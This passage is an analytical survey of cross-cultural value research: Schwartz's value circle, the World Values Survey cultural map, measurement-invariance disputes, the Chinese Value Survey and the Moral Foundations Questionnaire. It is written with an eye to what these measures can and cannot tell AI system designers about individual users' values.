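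The order of the regions was usually close to the prediction. Ten samples matched it exactly, and the median sample needed 1.7 moves to match. Only one sample, of teachers in Taiwan, fitted no better than a random order might, and it needed seven moves. The two broad contrasts were even more consistent. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. The evidence is weaker for the ten values than for the four groups, because some values often lacked a region of their own. Conformity had one in only 60% of the samples, compared with 94% for achievement.

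Counting mixtures of neighbouring values as successes makes the theory harder to refute, but a value could still fail the test. Schwartz included items for a possible eleventh value, spirituality, but they formed a distinct region in only 42% of the samples, even after he relaxed the criterion. He concluded that spirituality is not a reliable value across cultures.

Schwartz and his colleagues later excluded eleven of the 56 items from value scores because their meaning varied between cultures. The excluded items included a spiritual life, inner harmony, true friendship and meaning in life. Excluding them makes the scores easier to compare but removes some of what people may care about most. If cultures differ mainly in what they mean by friendship or a spiritual life, comparing them on the other 45 items will make them look more alike than they are.

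Part of the circular pattern may also reflect language, since items with similar meanings, such as "an exciting life" and "a varied life", should correlate wherever people understand the words. The oppositions are more informative, because values such as creativity and obedience fall on opposite sides of the circle without being antonyms. The theory also predicts how values relate to other attitudes. Among 151 Jewish teachers in Israel, readiness for social contact with Arabs correlated most positively with universalism (0.40) and most negatively with tradition (−0.41), and the correlations for the other values followed almost exactly the predicted order around the circle.

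Schwartz found that his circular model fits European and other Western samples somewhat better than those from East Asia and South America. *The structural organization of human values* (2011), which uses the European Social Survey, supports the circle but finds fewer deviations from it in more developed societies. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* calls earlier validation results from China inconsistent. Schwartz limits the test to literate cultures and claims near-universality only for the four groups of values and their two contrasts, not for the exact order of the ten values.

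### Shared structure and shared priorities

People in two countries can share this structure and still have very different priorities. The circle reflects correlations between values, while average ratings show a country's priorities. If everyone in a country rated the power items two points higher, power might rise from last place to near the top, but the correlations, and therefore the circle, would stay the same. A shared circle shows that similar values go together in both countries. For example, people who care unusually strongly about tradition tend to give novelty lower priority. An AI system could use this to guess some of a person's values from others, but it would still have to find out which values that person ranks highest.

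Priorities therefore need separate evidence. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average ratings in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then repeated the comparison with about 14,000 teachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. Together the samples covered 63 nations. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for differences between samples in how people used the scale.

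| Value | General samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

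Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's averages for the ten values with those of the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Most nations ranked benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

African samples were the main exception, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In all the black African samples, conformity ranked first and self-direction ranked unusually low. Some of these samples gave unreliable data, but the African nations agreed closely with each other (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students), which suggests that the different ranking is real. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute it to large, hierarchical households, where people need to follow rules to live together and children have little privacy in which to develop independence.

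A correlation of 0.9 also leaves room for substantial disagreement. It is based on only ten averages, and the wide gap between benevolence and power raises it considerably. American students' priorities had a correlation of 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet the Americans ranked hedonism third and universalism seventh, the reverse of the international student average. An AI system that relied on the shared ordering would get these students' priorities wrong when their own pleasure conflicted with the welfare of strangers.

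The order could also depend on which items represent each value. Schwartz and Bardi checked this by randomly splitting each value's items into two halves 20 times and comparing the averages. The mean correlation between the halves was 0.82, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires. This suggests that the order does not depend on a few particular items, although both halves came from the same pool.

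People everywhere may also order values similarly because they know which answers sound good, and this is harder to rule out. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who are keener to present themselves well do not rate values as more important. But comparing people with one another cannot reveal a bias that they all share, and Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the shared ordering makes such a bias plausible. They suggest that societies teach benevolence because groups depend on cooperation, and discourage the pursuit of power because it damages relationships. If so, nearly everyone learns that helpfulness is admirable and that wanting power is not. The shared ordering is then good evidence that people have a common standard, but weaker evidence that they choose the same things.

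### Differences within countries

National averages also hide differences between people in the same country. Calculating how much of the variation lies between countries requires knowing how much national averages differ and how much individuals differ within each nation, and Schwartz and Bardi report only the first. Across their 13 general samples, the standard deviation of the national averages was 0.27 for benevolence and 0.55 for tradition. If individuals within each nation had a standard deviation of 1, which is an assumed figure, differences between countries would account for about 7% of the variation in benevolence (0.27²/(0.27² + 1²)) and about 23% in tradition. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018) reports that earlier research did find clearly more variation within countries than between them, which makes a person's nationality a poor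 guide to their values.

Witte and colleagues object to describing a culture by its average member. If half of a country's people put power first and universalism last, and the other half do the reverse, the averages show a moderate interest in both, which describes nobody in the country. They propose comparing each person's ranking with ten ideal rankings, one for each value on the circle. They assign a person to a type if the person's ranking has a correlation of at least 0.50 with the ideal ranking for that type, and then compare how common each type is in different countries. Two countries with the same averages could have very different mixes of types.

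### Portraits, and whether countries can be compared

Some populations find it too difficult to rate abstract words on a nine-point scale, so Schwartz and his colleagues devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses short portraits of people instead. One portrait for self-direction begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." The first version had 40 portraits. The European Social Survey uses a 21-portrait version, with two portraits for each value except universalism, which has the three that Zercher and colleagues tested.

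Davidov and colleagues tested measurement invariance with the first round of that survey, which covered 39,596 people in 20 countries in 2002 and 2003. They could not separate all ten values in any country. They had to merge pairs that correlated too strongly, which left five to eight distinct values, depending on the country. Of the 61 pairs they merged, 59 were neighbours on the circle, so the results fit the theory's order but not its finer distinctions. For the comparison across countries, they combined power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values.

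This model had a comparative fit index of 0.91 after Davidov and colleagues let a few items count towards a second value. The index stayed at 0.91 when they required equal loadings in every country, so they accepted metric invariance. It fell to 0.82 when they also required equal intercepts, a far larger drop than the 0.01 allowed by the convention described earlier. They concluded that researchers should not compare the averages of all seven values across the 20 countries.

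Davidov and colleagues could still compare Denmark and Spain on every value after letting the intercepts of five items differ between the two countries. On the six-point scale, Spaniards gave security 0.91 points more importance than Danes did, and Danes gave hedonism 0.40 points more than Spaniards did. The correlations among the seven values also differed across the 20 countries, so many countries may share the order of the values around the circle but differ in how strongly those values conflict.

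*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* extends the test to 374,565 people in 261 European Social Survey samples collected between 2002 and 2024. It reports that the theory fits the data as a whole, and that researchers can compare countries' average value patterns if they ignore when the data were collected, which is more favourable than the 2008 result. But the results of separate survey rounds may not be comparable. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once met metric invariance over time, the model's fit worsened over the years, and the basic structure of values changed. A rise in a country's universalism score could therefore mean that its people care more about strangers, or that the items no longer measure the same thing.

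The questionnaire is also changing. In 2002 and 2003, 86% of respondents answered the value questions with an interviewer present. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) has since revised the scale for people who fill it in on their own. Researchers who compare new answers with old ones will need to separate changes in values from the effects of the new wording and setting.

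In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for others, protection of nature and tolerance, and power into dominance over people and control of resources. They also added humility and face, which concerns protecting one's public image. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* describes the current questionnaire, which has 57 portraits, three for each value. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) gave it to 53,472 people in 32 language versions, and *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* reports that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. The longer questionnaire can thus make many of the distinctions that 21 portraits could not, but reliable scores alone do not make countries' averages comparable.

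### The same value, different acts

Two people who give a value the same importance may have different behaviour in mind. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, by Paul Hanel and colleagues, examined this among students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In the first study, 630 students gave examples of behaviour that expressed particular values. The typical examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways and also varied widely within each country.

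In the second study, 677 students had to match examples of behaviour to the values they expressed. They could do so even when only people from another country had come up with the example. The students therefore seemed to share the abstract meaning of the values, although different acts came to mind first. Suppose helpfulness makes one student think of giving money to a relative and another think of volunteering for a charity. Each would recognise the other's example as helpful, and both might rate helpfulness 6 out of 7.

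These studies used students, so they cannot show how common such differences are in the three populations, but they do show why people who give the same answers on a questionnaire can still disagree about how to act. An AI system that knew only the two ratings would have no reason to treat the students differently, even if one wanted help sending money home and the other wanted help finding a charity.

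## The World Values Survey and its map of cultures

Morris surveyed most of his countries only once, so he could not show whether their values were converging. The World Values Survey allows comparisons over time because researchers have repeated many of its questions for more than forty years. It grew out of a 1981 European survey and samples whole adult populations, not only students. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two axes and drew a map of the world's cultures, which has appeared in at least a dozen textbooks. A designer could adjust an AI system to match a country's position on this map, but this would work only if the position is a good guide to the values of the people who live there.

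### Waves and samples

Researchers carry out the survey in waves that each take several years. In seven waves, national teams surveyed 120 societies with 94.5% of the world's population, according to Alexander's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the report on a South African project that began in 2022. The latest complete dataset, described in European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, combines the seventh wave with a sister survey in Europe. It includes answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, nearly all collected between 2017 and 2022.

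Fieldwork for the eighth wave began in January 2024 and is still under way. *WVS World Values Survey*, a page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, gives 2026 as the planned end, while Alexander expects fieldwork to finish by the end of 2028. In South Africa, interviewers questioned 4,000 people in seven languages in the last three months of 2024. The first European country began only in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. Anyone who wants a worldwide picture in late 2026 must therefore use answers up to nine years old.

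The samples are meant to represent all residents aged 18 and over, but the eighth-wave rules published by WVS Indonesia allow national teams to leave out some thinly populated regions and to include migrant workers only after 24 months in the country. Someone who moved abroad for work last year may therefore be missing from the averages of both their home country and their new one.

### Ten items and two axes

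Inglehart and Welzel originally built the two axes from ten items. The table summarises the wording in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values* and gives the answers that move a country towards the traditional or survival pole.

| Axis | Item | Answer at the traditional or survival pole |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional against secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | Very important |
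| | Whether abortion can be justified | Never |
| | Pride in one's nationality | Very proud |
| | Greater respect for authority in future | A good thing |
| | Qualities that children should learn | Obedience and religious faith, not independence and determination |
| Survival against self-expression | Happiness | Not happy |
| | Signing a petition | Would never do it |
| | Whether homosexuality can be justified | Never |
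| | Trust in other people | One needs to be very careful |
| | The two most important goals for the nation | Order and fighting rising prices, not freedom of speech and more say for the people |

In the factor analyses described so far, each data point was one person's set of answers. Inglehart and Welzel instead use country-level analysis, in which each data point is one country's average answers. They look for items whose averages rise and fall together from one country to the next. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that two factors account for more than 70% of the variation among countries in the ten indicators.

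Invented figures for Italy show how a country gets its position on the map. Suppose Italians rate the importance of God at 7.6 on average, the mean of all countries is 7.0 and the standard deviation between countries is 2.0. Italy then lies 0.3 standard deviations towards the traditional pole, so it scores −0.3 on this item. If its scores on abortion, pride, authority and children's qualities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the average of the five is 0.1. Scores of −0.2, 0.3, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 on the other five items also give an average of 0.1 on the survival axis. A factor analysis would weight the items by their loadings, but this example weights them equally for simplicity. These averages would put Italy almost exactly in the middle of the map. Inglehart and Welzel's map for 2005–2007 also puts it there, close to Spain.

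A score near the centre of the map is hard to interpret, because different combinations of answers can produce it. A country where people are devout but accept abortion could have the same score as one where people are moderate about both. The corners are easier to interpret, because a country can reach one only if its answers to most items point the same way. Egypt, Morocco and Qatar lie towards the traditional and survival poles, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway towards the opposite ones, according to the science news service idw.

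The names of the axes suggest more than their items measure. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the survival axis as a measure of how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives, but none of the axis's five items mentions kin. Some of the items are also doubtful measures of values. Happiness is a state of mind, and signing a petition is an act that depends partly on whether it is safe. Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, also question the use of happiness and point out that national pride is an odd sign of traditional values, since modern nationalism is a product of modernisation.

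Different questions can produce different axes. In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) chose questions from the same surveys to resemble the dimensions of national culture that Geert Hofstede had found among IBM employees. They called the three resulting dimensions collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust.

### Why countries are where they are

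Inglehart and Welzel explain the map by economic development. In their account, industrialisation makes societies more secular and bureaucratic. Later, when people grow up taking survival for granted and work in jobs that require independent judgement, they put more weight on self-expression. A society's history also affects its values. English-speaking countries are more traditional than their wealth would predict, and decades of communist rule made societies more secular and more concerned with survival.

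Inglehart and Welzel (2005) tested this account in *Exploring the Unknown* by predicting each country's position from its income per person, the make-up of its workforce, its years under communism and its cultural zone, such as Catholic Europe or Latin America. On average, a country's predicted and observed positions fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map's area. That is a good result, though less precise than it sounds, because a circle with 2% of a square map's area is about 16% as wide as the map.

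Economic factors alone explained 76% of the variation on the survival axis, and adding the cultural zones raised this only to 79%. On the traditional axis, economic factors explained 33%, and adding the zones raised this to 76%. A country's place on the survival axis therefore depends heavily on its wealth, or on something that goes with wealth. A designer who tuned an AI system to that axis would largely be tuning it to income.

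### Why averages do not describe persons

The answers to two survey questions can correlate strongly across countries without correlating at all among people within any one country. In this invented example, interviewers ask 100 people in each of three countries about trust and petitions.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who trust others | 20 | 50 | 80 | 150 |
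| Those among them who have signed a petition | 4 (20%) | 25 (50%) | 64 (80%) | 93 (62%) |
| People who do not trust others | 80 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Those among them who have signed a petition | 16 (20%) | 25 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 57 (38%) |

The countries with more trust also have more signatures, and the correlation between the three pairs of averages is 1. Yet within each country, people who trust others are exactly as likely to have signed as people who do not. Pooling all 300 people is also misleading. People who trust others then appear much more likely to have signed (62% against 38%), but only because more of them live in country C.

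A country-level factor does not show that a person who gives one "self-expression" answer will tend to give the others. The relationship among individuals could even run the other way. So an AI system that learned from the map should not infer that a user in country A is likely to sign petitions because she trusts strangers, or that she would start signing them if she became more trusting.

Researchers call such an inference the ecological fallacy, after an article by the sociologist William Robinson. Inglehart and Welzel accept his point but maintain that national averages are still legitimate. Economists use income per head without assuming that it describes each citizen, and an average of attitudes can be just as real a feature of a country. This is a fair defence of the map as a description of countries, but an AI system that serves individual users needs information about those users'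 own values.

A correlation found in one group of countries may not hold in another. Korotayev and colleagues used national averages on Schwartz's values and found no significant relationship worldwide between openness to change and self-enhancement. The correlation was −0.35 in Europe and its former settlement colonies and +0.65 in Asia and Africa, and the two largely cancelled out in the worldwide figure.

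Inglehart and Welzel also argue that nationality predicts these values far better than education, income or sex. On their map, university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans. They say Italians overlap surprisingly little with most other nationalities, whose averages lie at least one or two standard deviations away.

But the scores of two countries one standard deviation apart still overlap a lot. If scores on an axis follow normal curves, a random person from the higher-scoring country will score above a random person from the lower-scoring one only 76% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, the figure is 92%. Nationality is thus more informative here than it was for Schwartz's values, where most of the variation lay within countries. One likely reason is that some of the items are about religion. The proportion of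 people who call God very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98% across countries.

### The dispute over comparability

Comparing countries' averages requires scalar invariance, and critics find that the indices fail much weaker tests. In 2016, Alemán and Woods tested the two axes with data from 1981 to 2014 and concluded that the scores are mostly not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". They also tested Welzel's newer index of emancipative values, which he developed from the self-expression axis. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that they modified the index and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with just one country in three of those four.

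Sokolov therefore tested the full index in all ten zones. The index has twelve items in four groups: autonomy (qualities that children should learn), choice (divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality between women and men, and voice (free speech and more say for the people). In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or not statistically significant, so the index failed even configural invariance, the weakest level.

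The choice items did much better. Under the more lenient kind of test described earlier, their loadings and intercepts were similar enough to compare average attitudes to sexual and reproductive freedom across all the countries. This result also raises a doubt about the map, which separates two of these items by putting abortion on the traditional axis and homosexuality on the survival axis.

Welzel and Inglehart replied to such criticism in 2016. According to Sokolov's summary, they meant their indices to capture patterns that emerge mainly, and sometimes only, at the level of whole societies, rather than a trait that holds together within each person. They accept that the items cohere weakly among individuals and attribute this partly to random error, which averaging removes. In their view, the evidence for a country index is its relationship to facts outside the survey. Welzel and colleagues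 defended the same position in *Non-invariance*, which treats a value score as the sum of its items.

Countries' self-expression scores correlate strongly with measures from outside the survey. Inglehart and Welzel report an average correlation of 0.77 with ten indicators of economic development and 0.79 with ten indicators of social and political development. The highest correlation, 0.85, is with a measure of effective democracy that they built themselves. The correlation with Freedom House's ratings of civil rights and political liberties is 0.70.

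Meuleman and colleagues object that bias can produce such correlations. If each person's answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 1,000 answers will typically be off by only 0.06 points. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone in a country shares, such as a response style.

A shared error of this kind could easily be related to democracy. People under an authoritarian government may hesitate to tell an interviewer that they have signed a petition, or that they want citizens to have more say. Suppose countries' true values are unrelated to democracy, but half of the variation in the index comes from a bias that follows democracy exactly. The index will then correlate with democracy at 0.71, about the same as the figure for Freedom House. A supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* includes a simulation of the same problem, in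 which country-level bias strengthens the correlations between attitudes.

To answer this objection, Welzel and colleagues would need to show that any shared error is small or unrelated to democracy. Inglehart and Welzel offer evidence that comes close. Average trust by country in their data correlates at 0.92 with results from the European Social Survey and the Afrobarometer, and average life satisfaction in 97 countries correlates at 0.94 with the Gallup World Poll. These correlations rule out much random error, but a fear of speaking openly would affect every survey in a country. A better test would be to ask the same questions in a way that removes a likely source of bias, such as by letting people answer anonymously, and check whether the link with democracy remains.

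Inglehart and Welzel find that self-expression values in 1990 account for just over half of the subsequent change in countries' level of democracy, after allowing for how democratic the countries already were. Because the values came before the change, this could also support their case. However, Korotayev and colleagues cite a study by Dahlum and Knutsen which found that self-expression values do not make democracy more likely, and that living in a democracy strengthens these values.

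The critics would need to show how much the failure matters. A failed invariance test does not measure whether a country's average is off by a tenth of a point or by a whole point. According to the supplement, Meuleman himself argued in 2012 that the resulting bias is often too small to matter. The critics' case would be much stronger if they estimated the bias in each country and found that correcting it changed the countries' ranking or weakened the correlation with democracy.

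A correlation with democracy is evidence that an index is useful for explaining or predicting political systems. Even if Welzel and colleagues are right in this dispute, that does not establish that their index describes what people in a country want from an AI system, or that its twelve items deserve equal weight in deciding how the system should treat those people.

### Values that move

Inglehart (2016) explains changes in values with two hypotheses in *After Postmaterialism*. The first is that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who lack security value it most. The second is that people's basic values mostly form before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

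Inglehart's longest data series uses the question about national goals. Materialists choose order and stable prices, and postmaterialists choose free speech and more say for the people. In six West European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in 1970, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. Critics had suggested that the young people of 1970 would become materialists as they aged. He followed each generation over almost 40 years and found that its answers shifted with current conditions, but these shifts tended to cancel out.

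Respondents have to choose between the goals, so their answers are ipsative, meaning that they show how each person ranks the goals but not how much the person cares about each one. Someone who picks "fighting rising prices" during inflation may care about free speech as much as before. This might explain a change between two neighbouring waves, but not the shift from 1970 to 2006, which is too large and lasting.

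Inglehart accepts that postmaterialist values have declined somewhat in the United States in recent years, which he attributes to stagnant incomes and growing insecurity. He argues that China has few postmaterialists despite its rapid growth because many Chinese people grew up close to subsistence. This explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows for delays of several decades is hard to refute with a few years of data.

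Beugelsdijk and Welzel looked for generational change more widely, among 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999 in 110 countries. Younger generations were more individualistic and valued joy more relative to duty, especially where living conditions had improved. Trust showed no clear trend. About half of the variation between countries came from lasting differences that development did not remove.

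Scores on the survival and traditional axes correlate at 0.95 and 0.92 from one wave to the next, and the World Values Survey calls countries' relative positions astoundingly stable. These correlations don't show whether countries are becoming more alike, and they can be high even when scores change a lot. If three countries score −1, 0 and 1 in one wave and 1, 3 and 5 in a later one, the correlation is perfect, although every country has moved and the gap between the outer two has doubled.

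Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) uses the World Values Survey to show that countries' values have grown further apart since 1981, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries have moved away from much of the rest of the world. Around 1950, Morris expected the opposite. The invariance dispute applies here too, since some of the change could come from how people answer the questions.

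An AI system fixed to one year's survey would gradually stop matching the values of the people it serves. If its designers had used the West European answers of 1970, it would still have treated order and stable prices as clear priorities in 2006, when slightly more people put other goals first. If values are diverging, a single worldwide setting would also fit fewer countries well over time.

Updating the system after every wave would solve only part of the problem. If new generations replace old ones while individuals mostly keep their values, a country's average can change a great deal even if few people change their minds. A woman who put order first at 30, in 1970, might still do so at 66, but a system that followed her country's average would have moved away from her values.

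## The Chinese Value Survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and what item lists leave out

Repeating a survey shows how the answers to its questions change, but not what people would have said about values it left out. Factor analysis cannot supply those missing answers, because it finds dimensions only among the items the researcher included.

A high percentage of explained variance is not evidence that a list of items is complete. In the earlier invented example, four items about care and success produced two factors, which accounted for 80% of the variance. The two care items alone would have produced one factor, which would also have accounted for 80%. Adding two items about thrift that correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.1 with the rest would produce three factors, which would again account for 80%.

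With only one item about thrift, the third eigenvalue would be 0.95, and an analyst who keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1 would drop the third factor. A value can therefore be on the list and still be missing from the results. Whoever writes the items limits which dimensions can appear, as Morris did when he wrote all thirteen Ways himself.

### Hofstede's dimensions and a Chinese list

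Geert Hofstede derived four dimensions of national culture from attitude surveys of IBM employees in 72 countries between 1968 and 1973. He kept the 40 countries with at least 50 respondents, according to Beugelsdijk and Welzel, and analysed country averages, not individual answers. Power distance concerns attitudes to hierarchy, and uncertainty avoidance is the need for order and predictability. Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is the extent to which people see themselves as independent rather than mainly as members of a close community. Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, is an emphasis on achievement and competition over care and cooperation.

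IBM employees do not represent their countries well, but a better sample would not have removed a Western bias in the questions. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, organised an international network called the Chinese Culture Connection to see what results a list of values from another tradition would produce. The network asked Chinese scholars to name fundamental Chinese values and turned their answers into the 40-item Chinese Value Survey. It gave the survey to university students in 22 countries and published the results in 1987.

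The country averages produced four factors. Three of them correlated strongly with three of Hofstede's dimensions, although the items, respondents and researchers were all different. This is good evidence that those dimensions were not merely a product of IBM's questions.

The remaining factor was unrelated to any of Hofstede's dimensions. Bond's network called it Confucian work dynamism because it included Confucian values. Countries that score high on it value perseverance and thrift and accept that rewards may come late. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.70 with economic growth between 1965 and 1984.

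The evidence for this factor was weaker than that correlation suggests. With 22 countries, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.87. The growth also came before the survey, so it may have shaped the values rather than the reverse. The survey had almost twice as many items as countries, which makes any factor solution sensitive to the choice of countries.

Hofstede nevertheless adopted the factor as a fifth dimension and in 1991 renamed it long-term orientation. His current scores for it come from World Values Survey questions, which cover more countries. Chinese scholars chose the items that revealed the dimension but not these questions, so the scores may no longer measure quite the same thing.

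The Chinese list also had gaps. It produced no counterpart to uncertainty avoidance, so researchers who started with it would have missed one of Hofstede's dimensions. *A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) later expanded the list from 40 values to 71. The added values might all belong to the existing factors, but they show that a list written by insiders can also be incomplete.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

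Psychologists had studied morality mainly in terms of harm and fairness, but people in many cultures also condemn acts that harm nobody. Researchers found, for example, that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out moral foundations theory in 2004 to try to fill this gap. The theory proposed five foundations on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which is the avoidance of bodily or spiritual contamination.

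The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, is when they judge right and wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with moral statements. The scores therefore cover only the conceived values that people apply in moral judgment. They can miss the value someone places on wealth, for example, because a person may value it highly without thinking it wrong to be poor.

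The developers of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire relied on people who had visited an English-language website to learn about their own morals. The questionnaire did much worse with students from 27 countries who completed a 20-item version. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites this test as evidence that researchers could not meaningfully compare countries' scores.

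In each of the first nine countries, the five-factor model estimated a correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible. This can happen when a model has more factors than the data can separate. The researchers then tried a looser model in which an item could count towards several foundations. It ran in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine. In the group of six, the comparative fit index was 0.87, below the usual standard of 0.95. It fell to 0.82 with loadings held equal across the countries, and to 0.62 with intercepts held equal.

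The questionnaire's short version and fixed item order may have made the results worse. But two other questionnaires did better with respondents in the same survey, and one of them was the work of an international team from the start.

Other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports that the five factors held across 30 societies, though the loadings differed between "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. Atari and colleagues object to sorting societies into just two groups, which can hide differences within each. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, finds only limited evidence for the five factors outside the West.

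### Splitting fairness in two

Critics also complained that the fairness foundation left out concern for equality. Suppose two people finish a job together, but one did most of the work. Someone who wants the pay split equally and someone who wants it split by effort can both say fairness matters a great deal to them. An AI system given only their fairness scores could not predict which division either would accept.

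Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). They wrote 116 new items for the six foundations and cut them to 50 in three rounds of testing, with 840 people in the United States and India, 971 in those countries and Iran, and 1,549 in the United States, Ecuador and China. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other nations and kept 36 items, six for each foundation.

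The results support the split. Across the 19 nations, the correlation between equality and proportionality averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In most places, how much someone cares about equality only weakly predicts how much they care about merit.

The six-factor model had a fit index of 0.979 when Atari and colleagues pooled all the answers. The index fell to 0.896, below the usual standard, when they fitted the model across the separate nations, although another index was acceptable. They then used a lenient test of invariance, which allows up to 25% of the loadings or intercepts to differ. Care passed easily, with differences in 5.3% of intercepts, and loyalty barely passed, with 24.6%. Purity failed, with 39.5%, so they advise caution in comparing nations' purity scores.

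The loadings also show that some foundations are narrower than their names suggest. The purity factor depends mostly on two items, about chastity (0.84) and virginity before marriage (0.79), while the other four load between 0.21 and 0.48. None of the six items is about food or mourning, so they don't cover the Brahmin rules that helped motivate the theory. Similarly, the three loyalty items about one's country load between 0.70 and 0.83, while those about teams and communities load between 0.10 and 0.37. Someone devoted to her town but indifferent to her country gets a middling loyalty score, as does someone moderately attached to both.

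Selecting items for use in many countries can make such gaps worse. Atari and colleagues dropped two equality items that had loading problems in at least one nation. Dropping such items makes comparisons safer, but it also tends to remove values that matter greatly in one place and mean little elsewhere. Schwartz faced the same trade-off when he excluded eleven items whose meaning varied. In the first round, participants could also tell Atari and colleagues that an item was unclear, which is different from being asked what was missing.

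### Tests of the new version

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) examined the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model reached a fit index of 0.980. A single-factor model reached 0.956, which also meets the usual standard, though the model narrowly failed on another index. The single factor could be a general concern for morality. It could also be a response style, because agreeing with any item raises the score.

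Purity was again the weakest scale, with an internal consistency of 0.58. Wild and colleagues warn that a questionnaire developed in Western contexts may overlook moral principles that matter in Ghana. They describe the ethics of the Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, which include hospitality and obligations to ancestors. None of the 36 items mentions hospitality or obligations to ancestors, so a good fit among the items cannot show whether the teachers care about them.

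How reliable a scale looks also depends on the formula. *The immorality of too much money*, which used the new version in 20 nations, gives an internal consistency of 0.68 for purity in both Argentina and Belgium by the most common formula. Atari and colleagues report 0.82 and 0.83 for the same countries with a different formula.

In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to test a German version with about 1,200 people. They will check whether loyalty splits into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country, as the loadings above suggest it will. They also mention that other researchers have explored liberty, honour and ownership as further foundations, so even the theory's supporters do not treat six as the final number.

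### What makes a life worthwhile

Researchers can also ask people what matters to them without giving them a list. Tafarodi, Bonn and colleagues (2012), in *What Makes for a Good Life*, asked 431 university students in Canada, China, India and Japan to imagine themselves at 85, near the end of their lives. Each student wrote down six things that would show their life had been worthwhile in their own eyes. The researchers sorted the answers into 30 categories, and two coders agreed on 96% of them. The table gives the percentage of students who mentioned each of several categories.

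| Sign of a worthwhile life | Canada | China | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and enduring friendships | 31 | 49 | 25 | 55 |
| A happy and healthy family | 30 | 70 | 19 | 35 |
| A positive impact on others or the world | 46 | 13 | 48 | 29 |
| A lot of wealth or assets | 32 | 17 | 29 | 48 |
| A successful career | 23 | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| Involvement in the community | 3 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| Having travelled the world | 27 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

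Friendship was the most common answer overall, at 40%, yet "true friendship" is one of the eleven items that Schwartz excluded from his value scores.

Tafarodi and colleagues argue that such conceptions of a good life cannot be reduced to a set of basic values. Two people can value security equally but disagree about whose security matters, how to seek it and when something else should come first. They say that knowing how a person will act on a value requires knowing what kind of life that person is trying to lead.

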